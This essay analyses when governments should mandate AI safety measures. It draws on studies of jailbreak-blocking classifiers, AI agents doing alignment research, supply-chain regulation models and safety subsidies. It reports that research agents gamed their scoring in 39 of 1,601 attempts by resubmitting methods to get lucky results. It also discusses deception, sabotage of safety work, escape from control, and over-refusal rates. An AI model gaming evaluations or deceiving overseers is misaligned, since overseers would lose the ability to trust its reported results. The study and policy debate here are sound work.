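*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described the first version of the classifiers. In an automated test, a model with the classifiers refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent without them. The classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent and raised the share of ordinary requests it refused by 0.38 percentage points.

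*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) compared the previous generation of classifiers with three newer designs. A serious weakness here means an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of the forbidden test questions.

| Design | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Ordinary requests refused |
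|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate checks of requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier first, an expensive one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe first, then a classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The probe in the last row is a simple calculation on the model's internal activity. It reuses numbers the model has already computed, so it needs almost no extra compute. It passes only about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all eight questions.

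The computing overhead fell by 96.5 per cent. Applied to the original 23.7 per cent, that reduction leaves about 0.8 per cent, close to the roughly 1 per cent that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The refusal rate fell less than Anthropic's comparison suggests. Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.05 per cent with the old rate of 0.38 per cent and reports an 87 per cent drop, but Cunningham and colleagues list the previous generation at 0.073 per cent, which would make the drop about a third.

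The cost fell 43-fold from the most expensive design to the cheapest. Newer classifier models and more efficient software account for a factor of about 3, the two-stage arrangement for 1.8, and the probe for 8. General progress in AI might have given Anthropic much of the first saving anyway. The other two required research on the safeguard itself, so a regulator who waited would have gotten them only if someone had a reason to do that research.

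Sharma and colleagues had that reason because they worked under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary promise to adopt stricter safeguards once models reached certain levels of capability. In May 2025, Anthropic deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 before it had determined that the model needed them, partly to refine them early. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) credits the policy with leading the company to develop the classifiers. Anthropic is assessing its own policy here, and there is no similar company for comparison, but its account fits the evidence that a requirement encourages research on cheaper compliance.

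A company can also change a voluntary policy. The 2026 version of Anthropic's policy introduces safety goals that are "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Anthropic also warns that one company may be unable to provide the safeguards that more capable models need.

By waiting from January 2025 to January 2026, a developer that spent $1 billion a year running its models could have cut the annual cost of the safeguard from $237 million to about $10 million. Assuming the research would have happened anyway, requiring the safeguard a year earlier was worthwhile only if it prevented more than about $227 million of harm per developer of that size. Other developers might have had to pay more, because Anthropic withheld some details of the method for security reasons.

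### AI agents as safety researchers

AI may also lower the cost of safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could mitigate ten known problems. These included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief).

For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature and proposed training methods. They tried each method on a small, openly available model for about half an hour on one processor and shared the results. They repeated this for up to 48 hours. They couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

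On each test, a method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. A method that raised a result from 60 to 70 out of 100 closed a quarter of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests using a geometric mean, so closing 40 per cent of the gap on one test and 10 per cent on another would give an overall score of 20 per cent. A method that made no improvement on one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

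The top-scoring method for each of the ten problems also improved the model's result on a test the agents had not been working towards. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose a method. The researchers covered seven of the problems, and the agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

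Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it was partly due to luck. But the agents were much cheaper. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would therefore cost about $130, and one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200, not counting the processors or the work of preparing the tests.

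In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This suggests that a weaker model can help align a stronger one. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the final score.

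If results like these hold up, they support waiting to regulate, provided the risk in the meantime is tolerable. Safety research will get cheaper as AI improves, with or without a mandate. Safety researchers could also respond to a late mandate faster than energy researchers responded to higher energy prices. Dugoua and Gerarden found that existing specialists produced most of the extra clean energy patents, and AI agents could relieve a shortage of specialists.

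But the progress that makes agents better researchers also makes AI systems more dangerous. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some failures may appear only in tasks that last for days, which are slow to test.

The agents also need a problem that somebody can measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that people find hard to check. Even if no AI sabotages the work, automated research could produce a convincing safety case with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then release a dangerous model believing it was safe. Cheap research on measurable failures is therefore weak evidence that the remaining problems will also become cheaper to solve.

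Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. The agents usually cheated by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance, and none of the reported methods involved cheating. But these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Rules that lower safety and customers who pay for it

The effect of a mandate also depends on which company has to comply. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a producer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The producer invests in safety first, the specialist can add more, and they share the revenue. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both.

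In the simplest version, each unit of safety adds 1 to the revenue that the firms split equally, and adding x units costs a firm x². The model then gives these results.

| Minimum level of safety | Added by producer | Added by specialist | Final safety | Producer's profit from safety | Specialist's profit from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.45 for the specialist | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
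| 0.60 for the specialist | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| 0.30 for the producer | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 0.30 for the producer, 0.60 for the specialist | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A minimum of 0.45 looks harmless because the market already provides 0.50. But the producer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.45 in any case, so it invests nothing and still collects half the revenue. The specialist does the minimum, and the product ends up less safe than it was without a rule. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has that effect. A minimum of 0.60 does raise safety, but the specialist pays for all of it. (It stays in business because it also earns money from the system's performance.)

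With suitable minimums for both firms, the product is safer and both earn more than they would without regulation. Each firm wants the other to invest more but can't rely on it to do so unless a rule requires it.

Laufer and colleagues prove that a weak rule for the specialist can backfire whenever costs have this quadratic form and both firms would have invested in safety and performance without regulation. A rule that applies only to the producer doesn't backfire. The model has only one specialist, and its firms care about safety only as far as it affects their revenue.

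Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a similar supply chain in which several competing firms buy access to one producer's model. Here a minimum standard never lowers safety. It raises investment if it is above the level the market already provides, and otherwise changes nothing. The results probably differ because Tsoy's firms negotiate the producer's fee after the producer has invested, so a producer that leaves more work to its customers can't charge them as much. In the other model, the firms fix the division of revenue before they invest. A regulator who wants to know whether a weak rule could lower safety should therefore look at the contracts between AI companies and their customers.

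Tsoy also shows how customers can pay for safety. If a travel agency's chatbot gives wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so it will pay more for a safer model or do further safety training itself. Competition generally leads these customers to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. The model's producer may invest too little, because it receives only part of what its customers gain.

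Fines can increase this demand. If accidents are inversely proportional to the amount of safety training data, a fine that doubles the cost of an accident leads firms that do some of their own training to use 41 per cent more data, which reduces accidents by 29 per cent. But a very strict standard lowers profits and may slow adoption or drive the producer out of the market.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the argument wouldn't apply to them. The travel agency loses business when its chatbot gives bad advice, but a company that buys an AI model loses nothing when a stranger uses the same model to plan an attack. When customers suffer the harm themselves, their demand may make safety cheaper without a mandate, but someone else has to create the demand for protection against misuse and loss of control.

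### Rewards for safety and the risk of early rules

One way to create that demand is to reward safety. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues that positive incentives are more realistic than mandates in the current political climate in the United States and could help governments learn what a later mandate should require. Arbel's proposals include:

- tax credits for companies that do safety research
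- tax credits for customers who buy certified systems
- preference in government purchasing
- patents on safety methods that competitors can license on fair terms
- a presidential medal for breakthroughs in safety

The research credit is modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded drug companies for research on rare diseases. Regulators approved hundreds of drugs for these diseases in the following decades. Arbel points out that drug companies already had enough money, and that the Act's credit changed how they spent it. Leading AI developers are in a similar position.

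The customer credit, unlike the research credit, creates demand for safeguards. Arbel gives 10 per cent as a possible rate. If the price of an AI service rose in line with its computing cost, that credit wouldn't have covered the 23.7 per cent overhead of the first classifiers, but it would easily cover a 1 per cent overhead. A modest reward for using a safeguard is therefore most effective once the safeguard is fairly cheap, when a mandate would be cheap too.

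The main objection to subsidizing safety research is that officials can't easily tell it from capability research. Arbel proposes audits, and also argues that companies already have such strong reasons to improve capability that they wouldn't bother diverting a small safety subsidy to it. But a company could also claim the subsidy for work it would have done anyway, such as training its model to follow instructions, and the government would then pay without getting any extra research. This is less of a problem for additions like the weapons classifiers, which have little use except for safety.

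Bryan and Teodoridis doubt that regulators know enough to write good rules for a technology that is still changing, and object to treating AI like a mature product. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, in 2021, was more than 100 pages long and never mentioned large language models, which became the main concern within three years. Like Gans, they use the example of light-water nuclear reactors, but put part of the blame on regulators. In the 1950s, engineers were studying dozens of types of reactor. By 1962, the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts".

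Bryan and Teodoridis conclude that governments should restrict AI developers in advance only when the harms are specific, foreseeable and preventable. For other harms, they find more support in economic theory for liability after the harm occurs. They also expect rules that set a goal to work better than rules that set a method.

The reactor example is most persuasive as an argument against rules that require a particular technique. A law passed in January 2025 might have required separate classifiers for requests and answers, a design that Anthropic replaced within a year with a safer and much cheaper one. A law that set the share of attacks a system had to block would have allowed the change. Waiting to regulate has a similar danger, because developers may settle on a risky method on their own.

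### Three possible mandates

The models give different predictions for a duty to block misuse, a duty to report serious incidents and a duty to prove that an AI model is aligned.

| Mandate | Act now | Announce now, bind later | Wait | What would reverse the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse safeguards | Best for large developers, at about 1% of running costs | Saves little, except for developers that need time to adapt | Saves little, and voluntary research may stop | Much higher costs at other developers, or no fall in misuse |
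| Incident monitoring | Best, if duties increase with company size | A few months' notice helps, but longer notice does not | Loses records that nobody can recreate | A small pilot that provides the same information, or developers that stop looking for failures |
| Proof of alignment | Amounts to a ban, or encourages unreliable proofs | Works only if the regulator can say what counts as proof | Reasonable only if the danger is low in the meantime | A reliable way to detect false proofs, or strong evidence of immediate danger |

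**Misuse safeguards.** Help with weapons is a specific and foreseeable harm, and classifiers can prevent much of it, but customers have little reason to pay for this protection. In January 2025, there was a reasonable case for announcing a mandate that would take effect a year later. Classifiers now add about 1 per cent to running costs. Another year's delay would therefore save a developer with running costs of 1 billion dollars only about 10 million dollars, and would leave the public without the protection for that year.

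The duty should fall mainly on the producer of the general-purpose model, because the cheapest design needs access to the model's internal activity, which the producer has and its customers usually don't. Laufer and colleagues' result is another reason not to put the duty on specialists alone. Smaller developers may need a later compliance date if they have to build the safeguard from scratch.

This prediction would change if independent tests showed that the safeguard costs other developers closer to 24 per cent than 1 per cent, because a later date would then save a lot again. It would also change if attackers moved to models they can download and run without a classifier, because the mandate would then be cheap but prevent little harm.

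An **incident monitoring** mandate would require developers to record serious failures and misuse and report them to a regulator. Much of the cost is administrative, so waiting for research to lower it would save little. The cost is more likely to fall as developers and regulators learn from practice which incidents are worth reporting. AI can do some of the reading, as when Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor to check all their agents' attempts.

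Incident reports are also useful whatever they cost. In Gans's model, some harms come to light only through use, and regulators can learn from that use only if somebody records what happened. The records would help regulators decide when other mandates should begin. A few months' notice would give officials time to define a reportable incident. The French labour rules suggest that the duties should increase gradually with company size.

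A general mandate could wait if a pilot with a few developers gave regulators nearly all the same information. A mandate could also do harm if developers stopped looking for failures to avoid having to report them. Regulators could check for this by comparing the number of failures developers report with the number independent testers find in the same systems.

**Proof of alignment.** Before releasing a powerful model, a developer would have to prove that it will reliably do what people intend and won't deceive them or escape their control. Nobody can do this today. Anthropic found that it is often unclear even whether a model has passed a given level of dangerous capability. It supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, but the results were ambiguous, and developers release more powerful models before such studies are finished. According to Anthropic, governments in California,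 New York and the EU have started to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, which is much less demanding than requiring proof of alignment.

Taken literally, an immediate mandate would ban powerful models. Society would lose everything those models could have been used for, and a regulator would have to show that the danger justified this loss. A regulator unwilling to enforce a ban would have to postpone the rule or accept weak evidence, which could be worse than none because it might lead to the false confidence that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

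Announcing a mandate that takes effect later has a different problem, because there is no agreed way to measure alignment. No car on sale in 1970 met the new exhaust limits, but exhaust could already be measured. AI developers would work towards whatever test they expected the regulator to accept, and if they thought the regulator would relent, they would also do less research. A government can pay for research now without first solving either problem. It can also already set deadlines for passing tests on failures that can be measured, such as deception in known situations.

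If the government waits, automated research will probably make those measurable failures cheaper to fix. The harder part of the problem could remain unsolved, because customers can't tell whether a developer has solved it and so won't pay more for a solution. Waiting is also reasonable only if the danger in the meantime is low, and nobody can prove that it is.

A binding date would make sense once regulators could recognise a false proof. To test this, independent experts could hide faults in a set of models and check whether a proposed method of proof found nearly all of them. Strong evidence that the danger was close to the level in Gan's main case would instead favour a ban now, even though no developer could comply.
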